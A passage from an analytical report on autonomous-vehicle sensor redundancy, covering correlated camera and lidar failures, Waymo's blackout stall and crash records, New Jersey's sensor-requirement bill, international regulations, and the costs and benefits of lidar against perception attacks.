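With *p* = 0.0001 and *ρ* = 0.01, the first term is 0.00000001 and the second is about 0.000001. Joint failure is then about 100 times more likely than if the failures were independent, and happens roughly once in a million hours.

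Ordinary weather could produce the seemingly negligible correlation of 0.01. Suppose one hour in 100 has heavy spray, and each channel fails in one per cent of those hours and at no other time. Each channel's overall failure rate is still one in 10,000 hours. Even if the two channels fail independently of each other within the spray, both fail in one spray hour out of 10,000, which is one hour in a million overall. Their failures are correlated only because both channels are exposed to the same weather.

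Improving the channels also helps less when the second term dominates. Halving *p* then only halves the probability of joint failure, whereas it would fall to a quarter if the channels failed independently. With the same correlation, getting back to one joint failure in 100 million hours would require each channel to fail only about once in a million hours. Testing each channel would then take about 3 million hours instead of 30,000.

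Testing the channels in separate fleets can't reveal the correlation, because measuring it requires both channels to record the same scenes. A company could collect scenes in which the camera channel failed and check whether the radar-lidar channel failed too. Among 1,000 such scenes, a correlation of 0.01 would produce about ten joint failures, while independence would probably produce none. But at one camera failure per 10,000 hours, collecting 1,000 failures would take 10 million hours of driving.

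Mobileye's paper on the design, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), allows for this. It assumes only that two channels fail together with a probability of at most *cp*², where *c* measures how far they are from independent. In the example above, *c* is about 101. With three channels and a majority vote, the car misses a danger only if at least two channels miss it. There are three possible pairs, so the probability of a miss is at most 3*cp*². The same limit applies to false dangers, so the probability of either error is at most 6*cp*².

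The paper's target is one dangerous mistake in a billion hours. To meet it, each channel can fail about once in 77,000 hours if *c* is 1, but only about once in 780,000 hours if *c* is 101. The paper supports a low *c* with reasons rather than measurements. Radar works in bad weather but may report irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but their errors differ because cameras tend to miss objects and lidar tends to report objects that aren't there. The paper adds that a car receiving these false reports will already be driving slowly, which makes a needless emergency stop less dangerous. These are sensible reasons to expect a low *c* in bad weather.

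### Failures that somebody chooses

Each of these probabilities is an average over ordinary driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* evaluates a sensing system on scenes recorded from many human drivers, which is a reasonable way to estimate how often failures happen by chance. But an attacker can deliberately use an object that both channels reliably miss, if one exists. The probability of joint failure in front of that object is close to 1, whatever *p* and *ρ* are. The altered traffic cone that camera and lidar both missed was such an object for the software it was designed to fool.

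Let *h* be the hours a fleet drives, *q* the probability of an accidental joint failure in an hour, *a* the number of attacks and *s* the share that succeed. The expected number of joint failures is then

*hq* + *as*

A fleet that drives 10 million hours a year, with *q* at one in 100 million per hour, can expect one accidental joint failure every ten years. Twenty attacks in a year, half of them successful, would add ten failures that year. Test driving can provide an estimate of *q*, but not of how often attacks occur (*a*) or how often they succeed (*s*).

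Separate channels can still reduce *s* because, as in any late fusion, a misleading picture can't corrupt the radar-lidar model. Measuring how much this helps would require having a skilled team try to defeat the car and recording how long they needed.

### What the channels still share

In 2020 Shashua compared his design to carrying both an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they were to crash at the same moment. The comparison works well for software bugs, but it leaves out events that can disable both phones at once, such as water damage when they are carried in the same pocket.

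Training data is the least visible thing that channels may share. To save human labour, Mobileye labels many of its training examples automatically. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz explain that this is easier offline, when the software has the whole recording and can use an expensive lidar. If the labelling software overlooks people who are lying down, two channels trained on its labels may both learn to overlook them. *The Safety Shell (2023)*, which compares several designs with more than one model of the scene, also warns that developers may let the main and safety systems become intertwined. That might happen without any shared component, for example if the same engineers bring the same assumptions to both.

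Two channels also need synchronized timing. The DejaVu attack worked by delaying one sensor's data, even though every reading was correct, so an attacker who can tamper with the clock may not have to falsify either channel's readings.

Power is easier to separate. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) describes a design in which camera, radar and lidar each have their own processor and power supply. But a fourth processor takes the majority decision, and if it fails or someone tampers with it, the three channels are useless even if they all work correctly.

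Maps can also link the channels. Mobileye builds its crowd-sourced maps from camera data, and in the 2017 design the car uses cameras to locate itself on the map. If the radar-lidar channel gets its lane information from that map, it still depends partly on cameras.

Finally, Mobileye applies the same safety rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, to both of its models. These rules calculate safe distances and the proper response when another car comes too close. If the car ahead brakes harder than the rules assume it can, the automated car can still crash into it, even if both models describe the road perfectly.

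### What only a camera can read

Mobileye assigns both channels to sense every element of the environment, but lidar and radar can't do all of it. Traffic lights are the clearest example. A lidar can measure a signal's housing and its three round lenses, but the laser's reflection is much the same whether a lamp is on or off. Radar detects little more than the housing and the pole. A map may show where the signal is and which lane it controls, but not its current colour. Even a car with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars therefore relies on cameras alone to identify the colour.

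The other sensors can sometimes provide indirect evidence of a traffic light's colour. If radar detects a stream of cars crossing the junction, a green light in the camera image is suspect. At a quiet junction, this evidence may come too late. Suppose a driverless car and a crossing car are both travelling at 50 km/h, and a building hides the crossing car until both are 20 metres from the point where their paths meet. The crossing car will reach that point in 1.4 seconds. If the driverless car needs 14 metres to stop, it has six metres, or less than half a second, to detect the danger and start braking.

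A radio message from the traffic signal, signed like the roadworks warnings described earlier, would be better evidence, but every junction would need a transmitter.

Some visual signals have partial substitutes. Radar can detect that the car ahead is slowing, even if its brake lights are hidden or broken. Microphones can pick up a siren when the flashing lights are out of view, although anyone can play a recording of one. A turn signal has no substitute until the other car starts to turn.

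Gestures are harder still. A lidar that measures every tenth of a degree places points about 3.5 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so about three fall across a person's forearm. That may be enough to detect a raised arm, but the car must also distinguish a police officer stopping traffic from somebody hailing a taxi. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* assigns the reading of pedestrians' intentions to cameras, because the clues are in the texture of the image.

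### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, as Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went out across the city. People posted videos of Waymo cars stopped with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

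According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, at which drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requested confirmation before going ahead. Waymo had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

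If staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive, the backlog reaches 600 after half an hour, and the next car has to wait six minutes.

As the blackout continued, Waymo suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since begun sending the cars information about regional power cuts so they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out less hesitantly. Because this information doesn't come from cameras, it reduces the cars' reliance on them. A false report of a power cut should do little harm as long as the car still obeys any lit signal.

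Lidar and radar could detect whether a junction was clear, but not whether a signal looked dark because of a power cut, a single broken lamp or something blocking the view. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, so the cars may also have had to interpret gestures. Signal transmitters would have lost power along with the lamps unless they had batteries.

Nobody attacked the cars, so the episode is only indirect evidence about attacks. It does point to another common-cause failure, since every car in the fleet depended on the same supply of confirmations. An attacker who could make many cars uncertain at once might block streets without making any of them misread anything, because the cars would stop as a precaution, possibly in the middle of a junction, where stopping is unsafe.

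### The driverless crash records

Waymo's latest safety figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Reporting on them in September, Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, noted that the company had for the first time expressed its results as a number of crashes avoided. Waymo puts that number at 841 for crashes with any reported injury. It also gives rates per million miles:

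| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 93 per cent lower, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent lower.

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports NHTSA requires, and takes the human rate from police records in the same cities. It leaves out motorways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes never reach the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

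An independent July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is less favourable to Waymo in places. It covered 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to the IIHS summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. According to the study itself, *Rise of the machines*, the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. By that standard, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

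ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles but only 35 per cent in San Francisco. According to Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, Austin was the exception to the overall pattern. Waymo itself reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. This doesn't contradict the 35 per cent figure, because IIHS included crashes without injuries and its data stop in 2024. But the human injury rate Waymo uses for San Francisco is more than three times the one it uses for Phoenix, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on how researchers calculate the human rate.

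The available figures aren't enough to calculate a crash rate for Tesla's driverless cars. NHTSA's school-zone review covers an estimated 1,000 of them, but a rate also requires the miles they drove and a count of crashes by the same rules. IIHS had mileage only for Waymo and calculated no rate for any other company. Its data also end before Tesla's robotaxi service began in 2025.

Even a good rate for Tesla wouldn't show what lidar and radar contribute, because the two companies' cars also differ in their maps, software, operating areas and remote support. Analysts in Quartz (2026) raised the limitation that Waymo drove only on urban roads it had already mapped. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) point out in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* that human crash statistics include a lot of illegal and careless driving, such as driving drunk or while texting, which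 a computer doesn't do. A camera-only car might beat the human average for that reason alone, so a comparison with people wouldn't isolate the effect of the sensors either. Waymo could get closer to an answer by replaying its recorded drives without the lidar data and counting the dangers its software then missed.

The records show even less about attacks. They don't include the number of attempts to deceive a Waymo car in those 271 million miles. If nobody tried, a car that would stop for any projected image of a pedestrian would have the same record as one that would ignore it. Even a successful attack might not appear in the figures, because a car that brakes for a projected image on an empty street injures nobody.

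## New Jersey's bill requiring a camera and two other kinds of sensor

Waymo and Mobileye chose to use lidar and radar alongside their cameras. A bill in New Jersey would require every driverless car in the state to have a camera system and two other kinds of sensor, which would keep out Tesla's camera-only robotaxis. It would be the first such law in any American state, according to The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla's Robotaxi with one line about sensors*.

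### Where the bills stand

The bill's current text is the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026). The Senate Transportation Committee approved it unanimously on 11 May and sent it to the Senate's budget committee the same day. The Assembly's version, A3968, reached the Assembly's appropriations committee on 1 June, and FastDemocracy's *A 3968* (2026) lists a hearing there for 23 June. On 26 June, LegiScan's *NJ S1677* (2026) still showed the 1 June referral as the Assembly bill's last action. In mid-July, Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) still described the measure as a "highly prescriptive" proposal.

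New York has similar bills. The New York State Senate's *S. 344--B* (2025) would apply statewide and includes a nearly identical clause in its definition of a fully autonomous vehicle. A camera-only car would not meet that definition, so the bill would not give it permission to drive without a human. The New York State Senate's *S. 10473* (2026) would apply only in Albany and Rensselaer counties and expire on 1 July 2028.

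New York's politics make an early vote look unlikely. Jefferson (2026) reports in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* that in February Governor Kathy Hochul dropped her own plan for driverless pilots, and that as of 21 September no company had approval to run a driverless service in the state. Two other legislators have introduced a bill to ban robotaxis.

### The pilot and its 50,000 miles

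The New Jersey bill would set up a three-year pilot for cars at levels 4 and 5. The state's transport department would decide who takes part, and nobody could test or operate such a car outside the pilot. At first a trained person would have to sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over.

To remove the human driver, a company would have to meet two conditions. The manufacturer must have tested the car for at least 50,000 miles in the conditions where it will operate, and have given the department an assessment that supports its safety claims. It must also have completed "the required minimum" of 50,000 miles on New Jersey's public roads, with a human driver aboard and without a major incident. The same miles could probably satisfy both conditions. DeMattia, in *New Jersey Law Would Outlaw Tesla's Camera-Based Robotaxi Tech*, calls them "crash-free" miles, but the bill rules out only major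 incidents, which it doesn't define, and doesn't count any incident that was not the car's fault.

A 50,000-mile test is too short to show much about safety by itself. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers had 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.19 per 50,000 miles. If a major incident means an injury crash, an average human driver would pass about 83 per cent of the time, and a car ten times as dangerous would still pass about 15 per cent of the time. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car is no worse than the human average would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. The test's limits give legislators a reason to add requirements about the car's design.

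### What the sensor clause requires

Each car in the pilot must have crash-avoidance systems that include a camera system and "two distinct sensing modalities". If the camera system fails, the other two must be able to detect and track obstacles so the car can avoid them on its way to a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside. The systems must also be able to detect pedestrians, brake in an emergency and keep the car in its lane.

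The clause doesn't name lidar or radar, although most commentators assume that manufacturers would use them. It also doesn't specify whether each of the two non-camera sensors must be able to track obstacles alone or only together with the other. If they only work as a pair, a car whose camera has failed would be unable to track obstacles after losing either one.

The Tesla Model X braked for a projected pedestrian even though its cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors were all working. A rule that only counted kinds of sensor would have allowed the car, but it would probably have failed the rest of the clause because its ultrasonic sensors had such a short range.

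### A broken camera and a deceived one

The clause's biggest gap as a security rule is the phrase "in the event of failure", because a deceived camera is still working normally. The bill doesn't define failure, so a camera system has arguably failed whenever it gives a wrong result. But the car would still have to detect the failure before it could respond.

The clause also doesn't specify what the car should do when its sensors disagree. Suppose three cars each have a camera, a lidar and a radar, and each can stop safely after its camera breaks. The first uses the lidar and radar only once the camera has failed. The second brakes when any sensor reports an obstacle, and the third brakes when at least two do.

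| The car brakes for an obstacle reported by | Projected pedestrian | Van disguised from the camera |
|---|---|---|
| the camera, with the others in reserve | Brakes needlessly | Hits the van |
| any one of the three | Brakes needlessly | Stops |
| at least two of the three | Drives on | Stops |

All three cars comply with the clause, yet the first is as easy to deceive as a camera-only car.

Still, the clause requires more than hardware. Without a camera image, camera-led designs like those Zhou and colleagues tested would have no objects to match with the radar points. To comply, a manufacturer would have to build obstacle detection that works without the camera, and research on fusion suggests that this is what makes real objects harder to hide. The manufacturer could then run this detection all the time and let it apply the brakes, but the bill doesn't require that.

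The clause works much better against attacks that blind a camera. If someone dazzles the lenses, a compliant car can still avoid people and other vehicles while it pulls over, so the attack stops the car without making it hit anything.

### Signs, hacking and reports

The two extra kinds of sensor only have to track obstacles, so they would not correct the error if the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85. The bill also requires cars to "comply with posted speed limits" but doesn't mention a map or any other way to check a sign. It does limit where a misread sign could do harm, because cars in the pilot may not enter school zones, construction zones or areas with high rates of pedestrian collisions. This is a restriction on operating conditions, the fourth of the five ways of relying less on cameras. School zones are easy to put on a map, but roadworks that began that morning are not, so a car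 might have to recognise them with the same cameras whose errors the restriction is supposed to protect against.

Another clause requires cars to meet "industry cybersecurity standards to prevent unauthorized access or hacking". Like the Michigan State framework, it does not cover altered signs or projected pictures. The bill's nine-member task force would suggest changes to state law on cyberattacks, and the transport commissioner could add any safety requirement the pilot needs. Either could address such deception without a new law.

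The bill would require each car to keep a recording that begins 30 seconds before a collision and includes its sensor inputs. Investigators could use it to check whether the lidar had contradicted the camera. But companies would have to report only crashes that involve a death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment or a pedestrian. If a projected image made a car brake hard without causing a crash, the state might never find out.

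The bill could also shift attacks towards consumer cars with level 2 systems, which could still rely on cameras alone and far outnumber driverless cars. An attacker could easily tell the two apart, because the bill would require driverless cars to carry a visible marker. An attentive driver in a level 2 car might notice the deception, though.

### The case for the clause

The bill's main sponsor, Senator Andrew Zwicker, is a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory who came to like driverless cars after riding in a Waymo in Phoenix. He told The Verge that he doesn't think there is enough evidence that "a single sensor with software can handle situations that humans can". He added, "Can we get there? Maybe. But we're not there yet" (Alvarez, 2026, *New Jersey lawmakers advance robotaxi bill that would bar Tesla's camera-only fleet*).

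Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Verge that a car today "needs lidar" to drive at all hours on most of New Jersey's public roads. He rejects the comparison with human drivers, who rely on their eyes, because software, unlike people, doesn't understand what it sees.

He also warns that design flaws can go unnoticed in a small fleet, according to Electrek's *New bill would ban Tesla's camera-only Robotaxi, not Waymo*. Suppose a flaw causes one crash every 20 million miles and each car drives 50,000 miles a year. A fleet of 100 cars would average one such crash every four years and could easily seem flawless, while a fleet of 10,000 would average 25 a year. In July, Tesla had 42 driverless cars on public roads in Texas, and Waymo had 577 authorised there, according to The Next Web.

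Zwicker's and Koopman's arguments are about ordinary driving and don't depend on attackers. Koopman's point about scale also applies to attacks, however, because the cars in a fleet share software.

### Tesla's reply

In mid-June, Tesla began asking its customers to oppose the bill. In *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677*, Tesla argues that the bill "specifically bans Tesla from the New Jersey market" and asks legislators to make it "technology-neutral" and base it on outcomes. Electrek reports that owners sent Zwicker's office about 4,000 emails in a day, many from people who feared losing the driver assistance they already had. Zwicker replied that the bill covers only driverless commercial fleets. The bill's text supports him on driver assistance, since its only rules for partial automation concern what sellers must disclose and how they may advertise.

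Some of Tesla's other points are weak. It objects that the bill offers no route to commercial service, but the May text allows paid driverless trips with the department's authorization. Tesla also attributes more than 94 per cent of serious crashes to human error, but that argument for driverless cars applies equally to those with lidar.

The demand for neutrality is harder to dismiss, because the bill would exclude a camera-only car even if it passed every possible safety test. The newer Teslas that stopped for a painted wall show that better cameras and software can fix some weaknesses without another sensor. *New Jersey's self-driving car bill would block out the people who need*, an opinion article in New Jersey Globe, also argues that costly sensors would make driverless cars too expensive for private buyers.

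Supporters of the bill can answer that Tesla doesn't yet have the outcomes it wants the state to judge. Alvarez counts 19 reported incidents in Tesla's Austin service up to May, with no major crash that was the system's fault. But none of the 19 involved cars with nobody in the driver's seat, so they are little evidence of how the system performs alone. Tesla's figure of one major collision every 5.3 million miles is for FSD with a driver supervising it, so the driver deserves part of the credit.

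Tesla can reasonably answer that the state would be asking for proof while preventing the company from collecting it in New Jersey. The sensor clause applies to every car in the pilot, including those with a safety driver, and the bill forbids testing outside the pilot. Tesla therefore couldn't use a camera-only car to complete the 50,000 supervised miles that New Jersey requires of other companies. It can collect the proof in Texas, but Texas has different weather and roads.

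The ban would be temporary. The whole act would expire when the department submits its report on the pilot, no later than six months after the three years end, and legislators could then drop the clause. But the report would contain no results from camera-only cars in New Jersey, so it couldn't show whether the clause had been necessary. A small supervised trial of such cars would have given legislators results to compare.

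Neither a sensor requirement nor a law based on crash rates deals with attackers as it stands. An inspector can confirm in minutes that a car has a lidar, but not that the lidar data can override false data from a camera under attack. Crash rates don't show whether a car can resist attacks, because a vulnerable car can have an excellent record if nobody has tried to fool it. Legislators who want to regulate outcomes could require an independent team to spend a fixed time and budget trying to make each car brake for false objects, miss real ones and misread signs. A camera-only car could pass. The test would be expensive, and companies would have to repeat it after major software changes. The team might also overlook an attack that somebody else finds later.

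### Regulating by evidence

Most international rules take the approach Tesla prefers: they require evidence and leave the choice of sensors to the manufacturer. UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. An approval authority first checks that the manufacturer has an organised process for managing cyber risks. For each type of vehicle, the manufacturer then identifies the critical parts, assesses the threats to them, adds protections and tests them. After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer must monitor attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. New Jersey's crash reports would not produce a similar record.

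The regulation doesn't require any particular sensor. Its annex of threats includes false satellite positioning messages and tampering with what a sensor measures, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor, but not altered road signs. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, so an authority could ask for evidence about altered signs and projected pedestrians. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection against threats to electrical or electronic components, and a manufacturer could argue that an altered sign doesn't threaten those components.

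UN Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It specifies what the car must detect and at what distance, but not which sensors it must use. The original version, which allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, required the system to detect the road and traffic at least 46 metres ahead. It refers to Regulation 155 for attacks. Unlike New Jersey's clause, Regulation 157 also requires that a single perception malfunction not cause a hazard, even when no part has failed, and that the manufacturer explain how its design achieves this. The drafters probably had ordinary misreadings in mind, but a deceived camera fits the description well.

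In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general. A manufacturer would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Assessors would audit the safety case, test the car on tracks and public roads, and follow its performance in service. The draft does not require particular sensors and leaves attacks mainly to the cybersecurity rules, so assessors could differ in how closely they check whether a camera can be fooled.

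China has made similar choices, though its cybersecurity rules are more detailed. Its mandatory standard GB 44495, which has applied to new types of vehicle since January 2026, combines a management process like the UN's with specific technical tests. The tests cover external connections, communications, software updates and data, but not what a camera sees on the road. Early in 2026, the industry ministry published for comment a draft mandatory standard for level 3 and 4 systems. The draft relies on a safety case and driving tests and does not require lidar.

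| Rule | Names kinds of sensor? | Asks for evidence about deliberate deception? |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey S1677 | Yes, a camera and two unnamed others | No |
| UN Regulation 155 | No | Yes for attacks on electronics, unclear for altered signs and images |
| UN Regulation 157 | No | Only through Regulation 155 |
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving | No | Mainly through the cybersecurity rules |
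| Chinese GB 44495 | No | For connections, software and data, but not for the road scene |
| Draft Chinese standard for levels 3 and 4 | No | No separate test of a deceived camera |

New Jersey could combine the two approaches without rewriting the bill. The commissioner, who could add safety requirements, could ask each company how its car resolves conflicting readings from the camera and the other sensors, and require a demonstration in which the camera is working properly but its reading is wrong.

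## What limiting reliance on cameras costs and what it buys

New Jersey's bill would make every driverless-car company in the state pay for two kinds of sensor besides cameras. Lidar has become cheap enough that its price is a much weaker objection than it was when Tesla dropped radar. But even a cheap sensor is worth buying as protection against attackers only if attacks on perception are frequent or very harmful, and there is little evidence of such attacks outside laboratories.

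### Crimes against driverless cars so far

Brown, Johnson and Tuptuk (2025), in *A scoping study*, searched the news and the research literature for crimes involving connected and automated vehicles. They found 70 news articles about incidents and 12 academic articles about crimes, but 64 surveys and papers about security attacks. From these they listed 22 crime threats. Experts at a two-day workshop added six more, then rated all 28 on how harmful, achievable, frequent and easy to defeat they would be.

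The highest-rated threats included illegal transportation, theft of vehicles and their parts, ransom and vandalism. Most of these crimes existed before automated vehicles. Deceiving a camera was not among the highest-rated threats, although a thief might do it to make a car stop. The ratings are expert forecasts, so they don't measure how often any of these threats has occurred.

*Securing Cloud-Assisted Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* refers to 63 real-life attacks between 2015 and the end of 2022. That total isn't limited to attacks on perception, so the number that deceived sensors is probably much smaller.

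The best-documented recent attacks are in Denver, where Waymo began offering rides in September 2026. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports that police believe one man has egged the company's cars at least 30 times. He blocks a car with his Toyota and traffic cones, then throws the eggs. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) explains that the cones work because Waymo's cars treat them as marking places they must not enter. Waymo's cars already have lidar and radar, and because the cones are real, another sensor would only confirm that they are there.

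Tangermann adds that protesters have stopped Waymo cars by blocking their cameras with cones. This is an attack on perception, but it blinds the cameras rather than showing them something false, and the car's safe response, stopping, is what the protesters want.

The Denver case also shows that an average attack rate can mean very little. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or nearly 50 million over the roughly 12 weeks of eggings. One man in one city produced roughly one incident for every 1.6 million miles the whole company drove. Unlike most accident rates, this rate could fall to almost nothing if he stops, or rise tenfold if a dozen people copy him.

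The man who egged Waymo's cars has faced little risk so far. Police have pictures of him and know which company owns the car, but a spokesman for the district attorney said the office didn't believe he had committed a crime, since there was no damage. Waymo disagrees, because it had to take cars out of service and clean them. Tangermann estimates that this cost the company a total of about $2,000. Even if that covers only the seven eggings in October, it is less than $300 each.

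An attack that merely makes a driverless car stop may seriously harm the passenger even without a collision. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports on vandalism in San Francisco that left a passenger helpless and in grave danger.

### Which attacks somebody might actually use

Researchers choose attacks that are new and technically interesting, while a vandal wants something cheap that works. Chakraborty and Chen tried to measure this difference in *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They reviewed 56 papers from 2017 to 2023 on physical attacks against perception, sorted the attacks into eight types, and estimated how likely a real attacker would be to use each type.

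They name seven factors that could affect an attacker's choice, but their first assessment scores only three: ease of deployment, stealth and cost. Each factor gets 1, 2/3 or 1/3, with higher numbers for whatever suits the attacker, so a low cost scores 1. The risk score is the product of the three:

Risk = deployment × stealth × cost

| Type of attack | Deployment | Stealth | Cost | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
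| Printed image of a road object | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch on a real object | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage covering a whole object | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Specially shaped object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projection, laser or infrared light, or sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

A printed picture of a pedestrian ranks first because anyone can put one up and it can pass for an advertisement. Attacks that use lasers, projection or sound rank last. Chakraborty and Chen put the cost of one laser system at about $10,000 and point out that people in the street would see it.

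The ranking is more useful than the scores themselves. A score of 1 doesn't mean that an attack is certain, and the 27-fold gap between the top and bottom scores results from choosing 1/3 as the lowest mark. If the lowest mark were 1/10, the gap would be 1,000-fold. Chakraborty and Chen call the marks subjective and say that proper values would need a study of users. Small changes to the marks can also change the ranking in the middle of the table. If the cost of a specially shaped object fell from high to medium, its score would double to 0.67 and equal the patch's.

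The assessment leaves out how often each attack works. A printed image of a pedestrian may be easy to put up and still have no effect on a particular car. Projection might deserve a higher stealth rating because it leaves no trace, though the projector is easy to spot.

For a designer with a camera and a lidar, the defenses at the top of the table conflict. The designer needs the "both" rule to counter a printed pedestrian, but the "either" rule to counter a patch or camouflage that hides a van.

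### The price of a sensor

Hesai, a large Chinese manufacturer, sold its lidars for an average of 1,297 yuan (a little over $190) in the second quarter of 2026, about 35 per cent less than a year earlier, according to 董 (2026), in *出货飙升之后，激光雷达行业步入大考之年*. An executive quoted in 江瀚视野 (2026), in *比亚迪：千元级激光雷达具备普及条件*, says the price of one unit has fallen from about $1,500 five years ago to about 1,000 yuan now.

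金融界's *群智咨询：激光雷达从8万美元跌至200美元* (2026) reports a larger drop in lidar prices, from $80,000 to $200, but it probably compares different products. The older lidars spun mechanically. According to the article, such designs are now used mainly on robotaxis and test cars, while mass-market cars use simpler ones. A robotaxi company therefore shouldn't expect to pay as little as $200 per lidar. Some carmakers outside China may also have to pay more, because Chinese manufacturers hold 95 per cent of the market and tariffs or security rules may make their low prices unavailable.

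The low price may also have reduced quality. 董 describes a recent recall in which a variation in a supplier's manufacturing process could damage a power chip inside the lidar, causing the driver-assistance system to switch off or fail to start. One industry official quoted there warns that manufacturers under price pressure tend to cut quality control and testing first. Requiring a second sensor for automated driving adds another part whose failure can end the journey.

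### Costs beyond the sensor

A lidar also needs wiring, a heated or washable window, and computing power to process its points. Fusion requires precise calibration, which adds to repair bills because a garage that replaces a bumper or windscreen may have to recalibrate the sensors. Radar has similar costs, though it is easier to hide behind a bumper.

Keeping a map current costs about the same however many cars use it. If it costs $10 million a year for a region, that is $2,500 a car for a fleet of 4,000 and $10 a car for a million private cars. This helps explain why crowd-sourced maps appeal to suppliers of consumer cars, and why a small robotaxi company may prefer to operate in a few cities.

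A car with cameras, lidars and radars can still mishandle a change to the road, even without an attack. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis with all three kinds of sensor after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites in ordinary driving (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

Disagreement between sensors also causes needless stops or waits for remote staff. Camera-only cars brake needlessly too, as Tesla owners have complained, so only the additional false alarms are a drawback of the extra sensor.

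### Carmakers that have added or dropped lidar

Lidar is becoming ordinary equipment in China. Carmakers installed more than 1.3 million lidar units in passenger cars there in the first four months of 2026, according to Gasgoo's *LiDAR Growth Accelerates as Non-Automotive Markets Take Off* (2026). An official quoted in 董's article compares the change to the spread of airbags and anti-lock brakes from luxury cars to all cars.

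禾赛科技's *内幕消息截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), Hesai's results for the third quarter, lists new orders from Cadillac, Geely, Great Wall, Leapmotor and a leading European carmaker, as well as one from Wuling for high-volume, mass-market cars. Hesai's managers expect the move to level 3 driving to increase demand for better lidars and for several on each car, according to 刘 (2026), in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*. They have an interest in saying so, but the orders are evidence that cost no longer rules lidar out.

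The American carmaker Rivian also plans to offer lidar. When it announced the plan in December 2025, it said that lidar would add detailed three-dimensional data and redundancy, and would help in rare situations. Castillo (2026) reports in *Rivian Doesn’t Need LiDAR, and Maybe Tesla Was Right All Along* that customers won't receive an R2 with lidar until 2027.

Volvo, by contrast, is leaving lidar out of its new electric cars and will gradually stop collecting data from the lidars on cars it has already delivered, according to *Новые электромобили Volvo будут выходить без иновационной опции* (Ханас, 2026). When Volvo first dropped the sensor from two models in late 2025, it blamed its supplier, Luminar, for failing to meet its contract, and said it wanted to limit its supply risk. That is a reason to avoid depending on one lidar company, but it is little evidence of whether lidar makes a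 car safer.

None of these stated reasons involves attackers. Carmakers seem to be buying lidar for ordinary driving and for level 3, so any protection against deception is a side effect. That protection may also be weak, because a company that isn't trying to resist attacks has no particular reason to choose a fusion rule that resists them.

### Where prevented attacks go

The value of an extra sensor also depends on displacement, the shift of attacks to other targets or methods. Evaluations of ordinary crime prevention suggest that displacement is common but seldom complete. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures in 2009 and found displacement in 26 per cent of 574 observations and the opposite, a spread of benefits to places or targets the measure didn't cover, in 27 per cent. In the 13 studies where they could compare both effects with the main result,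 displacement to nearby places was usually smaller than the reduction in crime.

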